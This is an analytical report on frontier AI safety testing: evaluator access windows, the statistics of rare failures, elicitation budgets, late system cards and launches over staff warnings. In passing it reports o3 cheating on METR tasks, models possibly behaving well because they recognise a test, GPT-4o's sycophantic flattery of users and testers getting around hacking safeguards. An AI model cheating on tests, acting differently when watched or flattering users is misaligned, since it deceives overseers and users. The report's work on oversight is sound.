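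The longest periods before that went to unnamed groups testing Gemini 1.5 Pro and to individual red-teamers. According to the GPT-4o system card, red-teamers had access from early March 2024 until late June, more than a month after the model came out. The Washington Post's account of that launch did not include these dates. Like the experts who tested GPT-4, the red-teamers saw a series of changing versions. Comparing their ten weeks before release with METR's two or three would repeat the mistake of using GPT-4 as a baseline.

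If access did shrink from months to days, most of the change had happened by the time METR got access to o1-preview in September 2024, seven months before the Financial Times story. There is better evidence that the stated testing windows for outside organisations have stayed short while the models have become far more capable.

The table includes only testing periods that someone chose to disclose. A company may be more willing to disclose a long period than a short one, while an evaluator has a reason to mention a short one, because it explains the limits of the results. Some tests did not happen before release. The UK institute, for example, had no early access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The most recent period in the table is from April 2026, so the table has no evidence on testing time for the models released that autumn.

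The number of days between first access and launch also overstates how long testers have to work. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, but indicated that its testing window was shorter. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. A list of outside evaluators with pre-launch access would still include Apollo.

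### What longer windows would buy, and what they cost

In January 2026 two papers proposed ways to make outside testing more useful. One of them, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), compared testing periods of different lengths, basing its conclusions on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. The researchers did not test the same model over a short and a long period, so their account of what testers gain from extra time is informed judgement.

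They argued that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. Evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try basic prompts in that time, but usually can't design new tests, build tools suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do this extra work and repeat each test often enough to trust the result. With more time, evaluators should also catch dangerous abilities that a quick test would miss and correct scores that make a model look more dangerous than it is.

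Testers need many runs to estimate how often a model cheats successfully. METR saw 5 successful cheats in 24 runs, a rate of 21%. With so few runs, the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to move the result, is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 35%. Halving that error would have taken about 96 runs, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Computers can do many runs at once, but people have to read the suspicious ones.

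The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which since July 2025 has described at least that long as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. Charnock and colleagues defined three levels of access, and even the lowest, which they thought suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, includes 20 business days. They found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more. METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest in the table, because 20 business days passed between its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and the release on 7 August. However, METR worked for only three of those four weeks, and it is unclear whether it kept its access until the release.

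With longer testing windows, company staff have to support the evaluators for longer, and the release may be delayed. Charnock and colleagues also pointed out that a model can change a lot in 20 business days, so evaluators who start early may test a version that nobody will use. To avoid this, the company would have to either freeze the model during testing, which would delay the launch, or ask the evaluators to repeat the most important tests at the end.

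Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers has to ask the same question many times to learn how likely each answer is, but needs fewer attempts if they can also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. These probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, which companies want to protect. Greater access may also come with restrictions on publication. For GPT-5, OpenAI shared sensitive information with METR, and in return OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's report. METR noted that no other report on its website had required such approval.

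In a paper also published that January, Brundage and colleagues wanted outsiders to examine the whole company as well as its newest model. Several of them work for METR or Apollo, so they have direct experience of the problem but also an interest in the solution. They proposed four levels of assurance, with the best current practice as the lowest, and considered the top two not yet feasible. Auditors would study slow-changing things such as safety culture and decision-making at regular intervals, review major changes such as a new release when they happen, and monitor the systems continuously in between. They warned that some audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so a long test before launch would not remove the need for later ones. Regular audits would still reduce the work needed during the testing window, because an evaluator who already understood how a company trains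 and protects its models could spend all of a two-week window on the new model.

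## What a shorter test can miss

What a shorter test misses depends on what the testers are looking for, and on whether finding it takes trials, hours of skilled work or calendar days. A company that halves its testing window can still learn more than half as much about a model if it hires more testers or buys more computing power, or if some of the lost weeks would have been idle anyway.

A trial is one attempt to make the model fail, such as sending it a harmful request and grading the answer. Companies can easily run more trials in the same time by using more copies of the model. If each trial takes a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours in sequence but only half an hour on a hundred copies. Skilled testers are harder to find, because few virologists also know how to test a language model, but a company that books enough of them in advance can still get a lot of skilled work done in a week.

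Spending more money can't speed up some tests, either because each step depends on the result of the one before or because the test has to follow people over time. For example, a study of how four weeks of talking to a chatbot affects lonely people takes at least four weeks.

### Known failures that happen rarely

Suppose testers are looking for a specific failure, such as usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and the model produces it with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

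| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 3,000 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance | Failures in a billion such attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | About 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | About 3 million | 1,000 |

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, because a model with that rate would pass the test 5% of the time. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the "rule of three": if none of n patients has an adverse event, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n.

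Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while companies' deployed models process billions a day. Most of those queries are harmless, but if one in 10,000 were dangerous, a billion queries would include 100,000 dangerous requests, and a 0.1% failure rate on those would produce 100 failures.

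When testing is automated, the length of the testing window hardly matters for this kind of failure. A company that runs 3 million trials instead of 3,000 lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, and with enough computers it can do so in days.

There are limits to what running more prompts can show. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If someone thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%, and it then passes all 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, the probability of the worse rate drops from 50% to about 7%. But if the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result only lowers it to about 44%. Kaur also considered a practical ceiling of 100,000 trials. If the worse rate is below about 14 in a million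 and the better one is half of it, even a clean result on that many trials can't halve the odds of the worse rate. For rates that low, a longer test of the same kind would reveal little more than a short one unless it went far beyond the ceiling.

A few good testers may be worth more than a much larger set of standard questions. In another of Kaur's calculations, which uses invented percentages, an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails to break a model, that result is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand failure.

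Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from small samples. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it did. Many queries that seem to fail have a small chance of working on each attempt, so they may work if someone repeats them often enough. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. They used samples of 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts were too low.

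This is good evidence for automation, but it depends on real queries resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, so their results may not apply to a person who learns from each refusal. The formula in the table requires independent trials, and 3,000 trials made by rewording 30 prompts a hundred times each are not independent. A model may also behave well in every trial because it recognises that it is being tested.

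### Failures nobody has thought of

A grading program can count only the failures that someone has programmed it to detect, so a person usually has to discover a new kind first. Suppose a skilled tester would take 60 days on average to find a particular new failure. If the tester is equally likely to find it on any day, the chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/60). That is 11% in 7 days, 21% in 14 days and 95% in 180 days. If the model had ten separate failures of this sort, the tester would find about one in a week and nine or ten in 180 days.

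The 60-day average is illustrative, because nobody can measure the average for undiscovered failures. If the average were 10 days, a week of testing would have an even chance of finding the failure. If it were 600 days, even 180 days of testing would have only a 26% chance.

The formula also makes assumptions that don't hold in real testing. It treats every day as equally productive, but testers may run out of ideas or get better as they learn how the model behaves. It assumes that testers recognise the failure when they see it and that the failure stays in the model for the whole period. Retraining the model halfway through may remove some failures and introduce others.

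The second week of testing adds about 10 percentage points, almost as much as the first, while the 26th adds 0.6. Under these assumptions, the case for extending a one-week test is much stronger than the case for extending a six-month test.

More staff can make up for some of the lost days. Ten experts who each work for seven days do 70 days of work, which would raise the chance of discovery from 11% to 69% if they searched independently. But ten chemists with similar training might try the same ideas, and adding people won't speed up a discovery that depends on spending weeks with a model.

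Automation replaces only some of the work of testing, because people still choose which dangers to look for. Jones and colleagues had one model write 100,000 queries to attack others, but the researchers had already chosen the chemicals and biological substances it would ask about. Repeating existing tests won't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users in a way that none of the company's existing launch tests measured.

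OpenAI had a similar experience in 2026 with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by its staff, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing deployment tests had not caught. It explained that a persistent model has more chances to take unwanted actions, which tests meant for shorter tasks may miss. Another month of those tests might still have missed the behaviour, so this case is stronger evidence for a longer period of cautious use before release than for a longer run of the usual tests.

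### Abilities that take effort to bring out

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), measured how much a model's score depends on the effort put into elicitation. It used results from up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, including software, mathematics, medicine and hacking. The researchers varied how many tokens, or small pieces of text, a model could read and write before it had to stop, and the largest budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Models could also summarise their earlier work to save space and submit another answer after a wrong one.

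With more tokens, scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point on several of the task sets, and newer models generally gained more than older ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimated the length that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, it was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A company that stopped at the smaller budget would have underestimated this length by a factor of about seven.

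A longer run is not very expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, models failed about 8% of the institute's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The total cost grows because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each, and because each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which left no obvious place to stop.

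A low score can also mean that the model lacks the ability. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens on hacking tasks from the Cybench collection, but a much larger budget barely improved its results. AISI thinks extra effort is most useful where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. To find out whether a low score reflects the model's ability or a short test, testers have to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising.

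These experiments varied computing effort, which a company can buy more of, rather than days. A company can run every task at once, but it can't always split a single task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Splitting the effort worked best for questions that a model can answer from what it already knows, and worst for tasks in which it has to keep working in the same files or software. AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a hundred attempts that were each shorter than that would all have stopped too soon.

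A short test usually gives a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI used that term in the o3 system card and warned that better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more. But a rushed test can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR caught o3 cheating, and the model could find some answers on the internet, so a hurried tester might have credited it with abilities it had not shown.

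Stopping early can also inflate a score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes running o3 at its highest effort setting on 100 of the foundation's visual puzzles. The model returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were right. The foundation refused to rank this result because the answers that came back first were more often correct and the missing puzzles tended to be harder. If it had counted the missing answers as wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

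### When the tested model is not the released one

Testers who start early to gain time have to test an earlier version of the model. According to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, a former OpenAI employee complained to the Financial Times that it is "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you ...", and the company replied that the versions were "basically identical".

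The reply could be true for some tests and not for others. Two checkpoints a few days apart probably have the same knowledge of virology, so a company can learn a lot about the second by testing the first. Refusals are less stable, because developers work on them until late in post-training. The safety margin matters too, because a small improvement before launch won't make a model dangerous if it was nowhere near that level, but it could if the model only just passed.

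OpenAI partly dealt with the problem by running its automated tests throughout the training of o3 and o4-mini, on intermediate checkpoints, and a final time on the versions it was preparing to launch. Similar scores across versions would be a reason to trust human testers' earlier results, at least for the behaviour the automated tests measure. METR's slower work, however, covered only earlier checkpoints.

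ARC Prize Foundation got very different scores from two models called o3. In December 2024 it tested a preview, which scored 76% on its puzzles with limited computing power and 88% with much more. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that this was a different model. The released model could process images, used less computing power, and had extra training for chat and other products. The preview had also been trained on 75% of the puzzle dataset, while OpenAI said it had not trained the released model on the puzzles directly.

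This comparison shows that two models with the same name can differ enough to make one's test results a poor guide to the other. It does not disprove OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times, because the preview was four months older than the released model, while the reply seems to have concerned checkpoints from shortly before a launch. The puzzles also don't measure danger, and the later model did worse on them. In an earlier blog post, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi similarly argued that the data in o1's system card did not reflect the version OpenAI had released.

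Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a more worrying example, because the later version was more dangerous. AISI tested one checkpoint before release and later received a newer one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

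Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identified the stronger version as the one Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend. Anyone who relied on tests of the early checkpoint would have underestimated what those partners received. There is no sign that Anthropic was misled, since it considered the model too dangerous for general release. But even careful outside testers with enough time can describe a weaker model than the one people get if they test an early checkpoint.

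### What faster testing can replace

OpenAI attributed its quicker testing to efficiency but gave no figures. It could have made a stronger case by pointing out that companies can now reuse methods that GPT-4's testers had to invent, and can run many of the tests on early checkpoints, so that in the final days testers are mostly confirming earlier results.

A company could run far more trials in a week in 2025 than GPT-4's outside experts managed in six months before its launch. If those experts had spent 2,000 hours, the most they are likely to have worked, typing one prompt every two minutes, they would have sent 60,000 prompts. A thousand copies of a model, each answering one prompt a minute, could answer that many in an hour.

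Delaying a release can also reduce safety, because customers keep using the older model while the company holds back one that refuses harmful requests more reliably. In the o3 system card, red-teamers generally rated answers from o3 and o4-mini as safer than o1's, and answers from all three as safer than GPT-4o's. This argument against delay is reasonable for ordinary misuse, but much weaker when the new model can do dangerous things its predecessor could not.

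The argument is strongest for known failures that happen rarely. If the tests resemble real use and the grading is accurate, a company can test for days instead of months and learn more.

Automation can partly make up for a shorter testing period when evaluators are trying to elicit a model's full capabilities. Computers can run hundreds of tasks at once with large budgets, which is a big improvement on a few experts typing prompts, but they can't shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. Automation also saves less time if people have to read the results, as METR did when it looked for cheating by o3. A company that wants to defend a short testing period could publish how its scores changed as it put more effort into elicitation, and whether they had levelled off by the time it stopped.

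More experts can help find failures nobody has thought of, but faster versions of old tests mostly find known kinds. OpenAI has a defence other than efficiency here. After the trouble with its long-running model, it wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company also needs close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier version. On this view, a cautious release continues the search for failures with many more people, and a few extra weeks of testing beforehand would add little.

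Monitoring after release is a reasonable way to find failures that do little harm before someone notices them. If a chatbot starts flattering its users, the company can restore an earlier version. But once someone has copied instructions for making a pathogen, the company can't take them back. For the dangers that the safety frameworks were written to prevent, monitoring is therefore a weak substitute for testing time before release.

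## Safety reports published after release

The easiest complaint to prove about a rushed launch is that the system card came late, because anyone can count the days between the release of the model and the publication of its card. It is much harder to tell from the delay how well the company tested the model.

### Three explanations for a missing card

A company that releases a model without a model card may have finished its tests and still be writing up the results. It may have run only some of the tests, for example checking that the model refuses harmful requests but not finishing the slower tests for biological weapons risks, or it may not have tested the model at all.

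If a company finished its safety tests before release, publishing the report late doesn't make the model more dangerous, but outside researchers lose time in which they might have caught a mistake. If the company ran only some of its tests, the danger depends on which ones it skipped. If it ran none, users will be the first to find any problems.

Outsiders cannot tell the three apart on launch day, and the card may not settle the question when it is published. The same table can include results from the week before the launch and the week after it. To separate them, readers need to know when each test ended and which checkpoint it covered.

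OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after launching the model in May. It had the results of its catastrophic-risk tests by launch day and could have published them then, but the card also covers red-teaming that continued until late June.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with the label "experimental" and without publishing safety results. Google described the model as its most capable yet. Within days it offered the model to all free users of the Gemini app, who according to TIME numbered in the hundreds of millions.

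On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, explained the delay to TechCrunch, saying that Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish the card when the finished product launched.

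The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. News outlets gave its length as either six or eight pages, and it had only a brief section on safety. Dataconomy reported that experts were disappointed to find no mention of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for dangerous abilities.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for the missing red-teaming results (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He said their absence suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before release, but that it might instead have finished and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full launch. He was reasoning from gaps in the document, not from inside knowledge. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate"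 and promised a fuller technical report later.

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included specific results from tests for dangerous abilities. It also mentioned outside testers for the first time, without naming them.

A later update, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), provides some evidence about Bankston's two explanations. On 2 April, the spokesperson had named two kinds of test: development evaluations, which track a model during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which are standard safety checks by staff outside the model team. The card covers tests for dangerous abilities separately. Google wrote there that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. It then gave results for Gemini 2.5 itself, but no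 dates.

Google may therefore have launched the model relying on its predecessor's results and finished the new tests afterwards. Google designed its framework to allow inferences from one model's results to later models, by setting alert thresholds well below the critical levels. If one model stays under an alert threshold, models developed before the next round of tests should stay under the critical level too.

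Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below every critical level, but it reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on protections. If Google learned this after the 25 March release, it had put the model out before completing an important test. If it already knew, it had followed its rules but did not tell the public about the warning for about a month. The spokesperson's statement fits either account, because the spokesperson described the testing before release as "including" the two kinds named, so there may have been others.

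The evidence is better for one outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, because Google itself told TIME in August that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. The institute had received earlier Gemini models for evaluation. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, but it's unclear from TIME's account when they had access.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name its outside testers and the exact dates of their tests. Google replied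 that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent checks "including by UK AISI". UK AISI did check Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only after its release.

PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argued that Google had broken the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. That charge is weak, because the promise sets no deadline for publishing anything and Google says it did assess the risks. PauseAI had a stronger argument about the promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, are involved in assessing a model. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct question about government testers. It gave TIME an answer only when the letter was about to appear.

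### Deep research and Grok 4

OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025 and published its system card 22 days later. The company told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the release. As with Google, the public had to rely on the company's assurance until the system card was published.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that there was still no model card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release, but the actual lag is uncertain. The date is that of the last update, so xAI could have published an earlier version. However, TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any report, so either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests.

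xAI later implied that it had tested Grok 4 before release. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) the company described its "pre-deployment safety testing" of the newer model as largely similar to the testing in the Grok 4 card. Microsoft, which sells access to the model through its cloud service, ran evaluations of its own. On its product page, *Grok 4*, Microsoft warned that it had found the model less aligned than others it offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. Customers have good reason to want this sort of information before they start using a model.

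### Which releases need a report?

Companies and their critics also disagree about which releases need a card. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for software developers without one. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that OpenAI would not publish a separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

The description was reasonable. In a comparison of rival models in Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 scored 66% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 55% on a test of repairing real software, while OpenAI's o3 scored 83% and 69%. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, with a system card. If the company had tested whether the stronger model could help with biological weapons and judged it safe to release, the weaker one was probably safe in that respect too.

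This reasoning doesn't extend to refusals, which depend on how a company trained each model, not on how capable the model is. GPT-4.1 was also more capable than GPT-4o, which had a system card. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave a smaller version to free users. This let far more people use the models but didn't affect the argument about the frontier, which concerned only the models' abilities.

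The word "experimental" raises a similar problem. If a report were due only once a company called its product finished, the company could put it off indefinitely by keeping the label, and Google's card of 16 April would have been early. By Google's account, it had already done the tests, and people were already using the model. Google had a fair point that results for a version it planned to change would soon be out of date, and it released an updated version on 6 May. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of its reports, Gemini 2.0 Pro came out "as an experimental model only". The list has no card for that model, although Google later included some of its results in the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

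The lag should therefore be measured from the day the public can use the model, whatever the company calls the release. A preview for a few partners doesn't count, so the lag for GPT-5.6 starts with its public release on 9 July 2026. OpenAI had limited the model to "trusted partners" for about two weeks at the US government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. During pre-deployment testing, the UK institute found ways around the model's hacking safeguards within hours, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release.

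Grok 4.5, from the same month, is a less clear case. Staff at SpaceX and Tesla tried it first. On 8 July the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, opened it to software developers and all users of the coding tool Cursor, but not yet to users of its consumer apps. This counts as a public release because anyone could sign up for Cursor.

Minor versions are harder to judge. For its 6 May update to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google repeated a child-safety check and some of the hacking tests, and relied on the March version's results for biological weapons and other dangers. The hacking results support this approach, because the new version solved 22 of 48 tasks in one set and the old version 21. But a small update can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o showed. Bankston worried about Google's plan to publish its fuller report "once per model family", because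 versions adapted for coding or hacking can behave very differently from the original. A short note on what the company changed and which tests it repeated would often be enough. xAI has published separate cards for minor versions, including Grok 4.1 and a cheaper variant of Grok 4 (*Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, 2025).

### Have the lags shortened?

The table below gives the time from each model's release to its first published model card. Some 2026 figures are upper limits, because the sources show only that the card was out by a certain date. For example, *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), written on 10 September, discusses the cards for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which were released the week before. A dash means that the sources don't give the date, though the company may still have published a card.

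| Model | Public release | First card | Reporting lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 days | TIME |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days; 34 to the fuller version | TIME |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No card | TechCrunch |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 1 day at most | Kahn and Nolan |
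| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | About 42 days | Microsoft; xAI |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None | TIME |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | Probably none | Google DeepMind |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | Center for AI Safety; SpaceXAI |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | July 2026 | — | — | Center for AI Safety |
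| GPT-6 Astra | Week of 31 August 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 10 days at most | Campsie and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Week of 31 August 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | 10 days at most | Campsie and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | Probably none | Google DeepMind |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Week of 31 August 2026 | — | — | Campsie and colleagues |

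Google's list gives the date of each card's latest update, which could hide a late first version. An independent count makes this unlikely for 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) measures the time between the first and last of four launches, and the dates on these two models' cards are also exactly 106 days apart. The two cards therefore had the same lag, most likely zero.

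The delay between a model's release and its safety report has shortened at the two companies with the clearest before-and-after evidence. Google published its report 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on launch day for Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's delay fell from about six weeks to six days, though the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may still have broken California law by taking six days.

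OpenAI's record is more uneven. It published its card very late for GPT-4o and three weeks late for deep research, but on time for o3 in April 2025, the same week it declined to publish one for GPT-4.1. The GPT-5 card came out on launch day and the GPT-6 Astra card within ten days of launch. OpenAI seems to have improved since 2024, though not steadily. The table has no late Anthropic card to compare with that company's 2026 figure.

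The comparison is also somewhat biased against 2025. Most of that year's cases are in the table because journalists noticed a missing card, while the 2026 models are there because they were major releases. A complete list for 2025 would include more cards published on time, so its average lag would be lower.

The evidence doesn't show whether Meta and Moonshot AI published safety reports after release. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 models and their documentation, includes Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 but gives only the month of release.

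### Reports that are on time but hard to check

A model card published on launch day can still leave readers unable to check the company's conclusions. One complaint in July 2026 was that Gemini 3.5 had no report comparable to those for rival models. The main Gemini 3.5 model at the time was 3.5 Flash, from Google's smaller and faster line. Google's pages show that the complaint was partly right.

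Google published a model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), with automated safety scores, a summary of red-teaming and an assessment of dangerous abilities. For most of these abilities, Google relied on its tests of an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and argued that 3.5 Flash was not meaningfully more capable in the relevant ways. It ran additional tests only for hacking, where earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold. In the card, Google concluded from these tests that the model remained below the critical level, but gave no scores for them.

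For Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, Google had published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in addition to the model card. The card for 3.5 Flash refers readers to the 3.1 Pro card for more detail.

Google's argument is plausible but hard to verify. In its own comparison, 3.5 Flash did worse than 3.1 Pro on a broad test of academic knowledge (40% against 44%). It did better on several tests of working independently, including one that involves operating a computer through typed commands (76% against 70%). Those skills are useful for hacking, which is a good reason for Google to run extra tests there and for readers to want the scores.

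Readers also have to gather the evidence from several documents. The card for 3.5 Flash refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data and known limitations, and to the 3.1 Pro card for risks and safeguards. Two months later, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) described a model based on 3.5 Flash, which adds another document to consult. Referring to earlier cards avoids repetition, but each step depends on the claim that nothing important has changed since the last full set of tests.

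*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes judging a system card by whether an outsider can trace the company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) falls short at the first step. The model scored 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and the company called its knowledge of dangerous biology "sub-threshold". The biology section gives no threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the model was. The company stated openly that the card's main purpose was to describe what the model can do.

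Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 cards and related documents, and found them hard to compare because companies run different tests. Even when two companies use the same test, they may give their models different tools or different amounts of time. Readers may need days to work out from documents this long whether a test was thorough, and millions of people may be using the model by then.

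## Launches that went ahead over staff warnings

Launching a model over staff warnings leaves far less public evidence than publishing a system card late. Three cases since 2025 are close enough to this kind of launch to examine in detail: an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days, the launch of GPT-5.2, and emails from two employees about poor monitoring, sent months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. All three concern OpenAI, which may be partly because journalists follow the company closely.

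### What counts as an override

A release counts as a launch override only if staff gave a specific warning or asked for more time on safety grounds before the decision to launch, and the company went ahead anyway to keep its release date.

A warning is specific if it names something the company could check or fix before launch, such as a strange test result, a missing test or a weak safeguard. An employee who complains that the company moves too fast may be right, but delaying one model for two weeks wouldn't resolve that complaint. The timing of a warning matters because, after something goes wrong, people often remember having had doubts, and a doubt that nobody voiced before launch could not have changed the decision.

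The company's reason for going ahead is the hardest part to prove. Executives may have studied the warning and concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it was mistaken, or they may have refused more testing because the launch date was too close. These decisions can look identical from outside. The best evidence is a reply to the warning, written at the time, that mentions the schedule.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

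OpenAI rolled out an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the decision to launch it. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.

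To train an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. But people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

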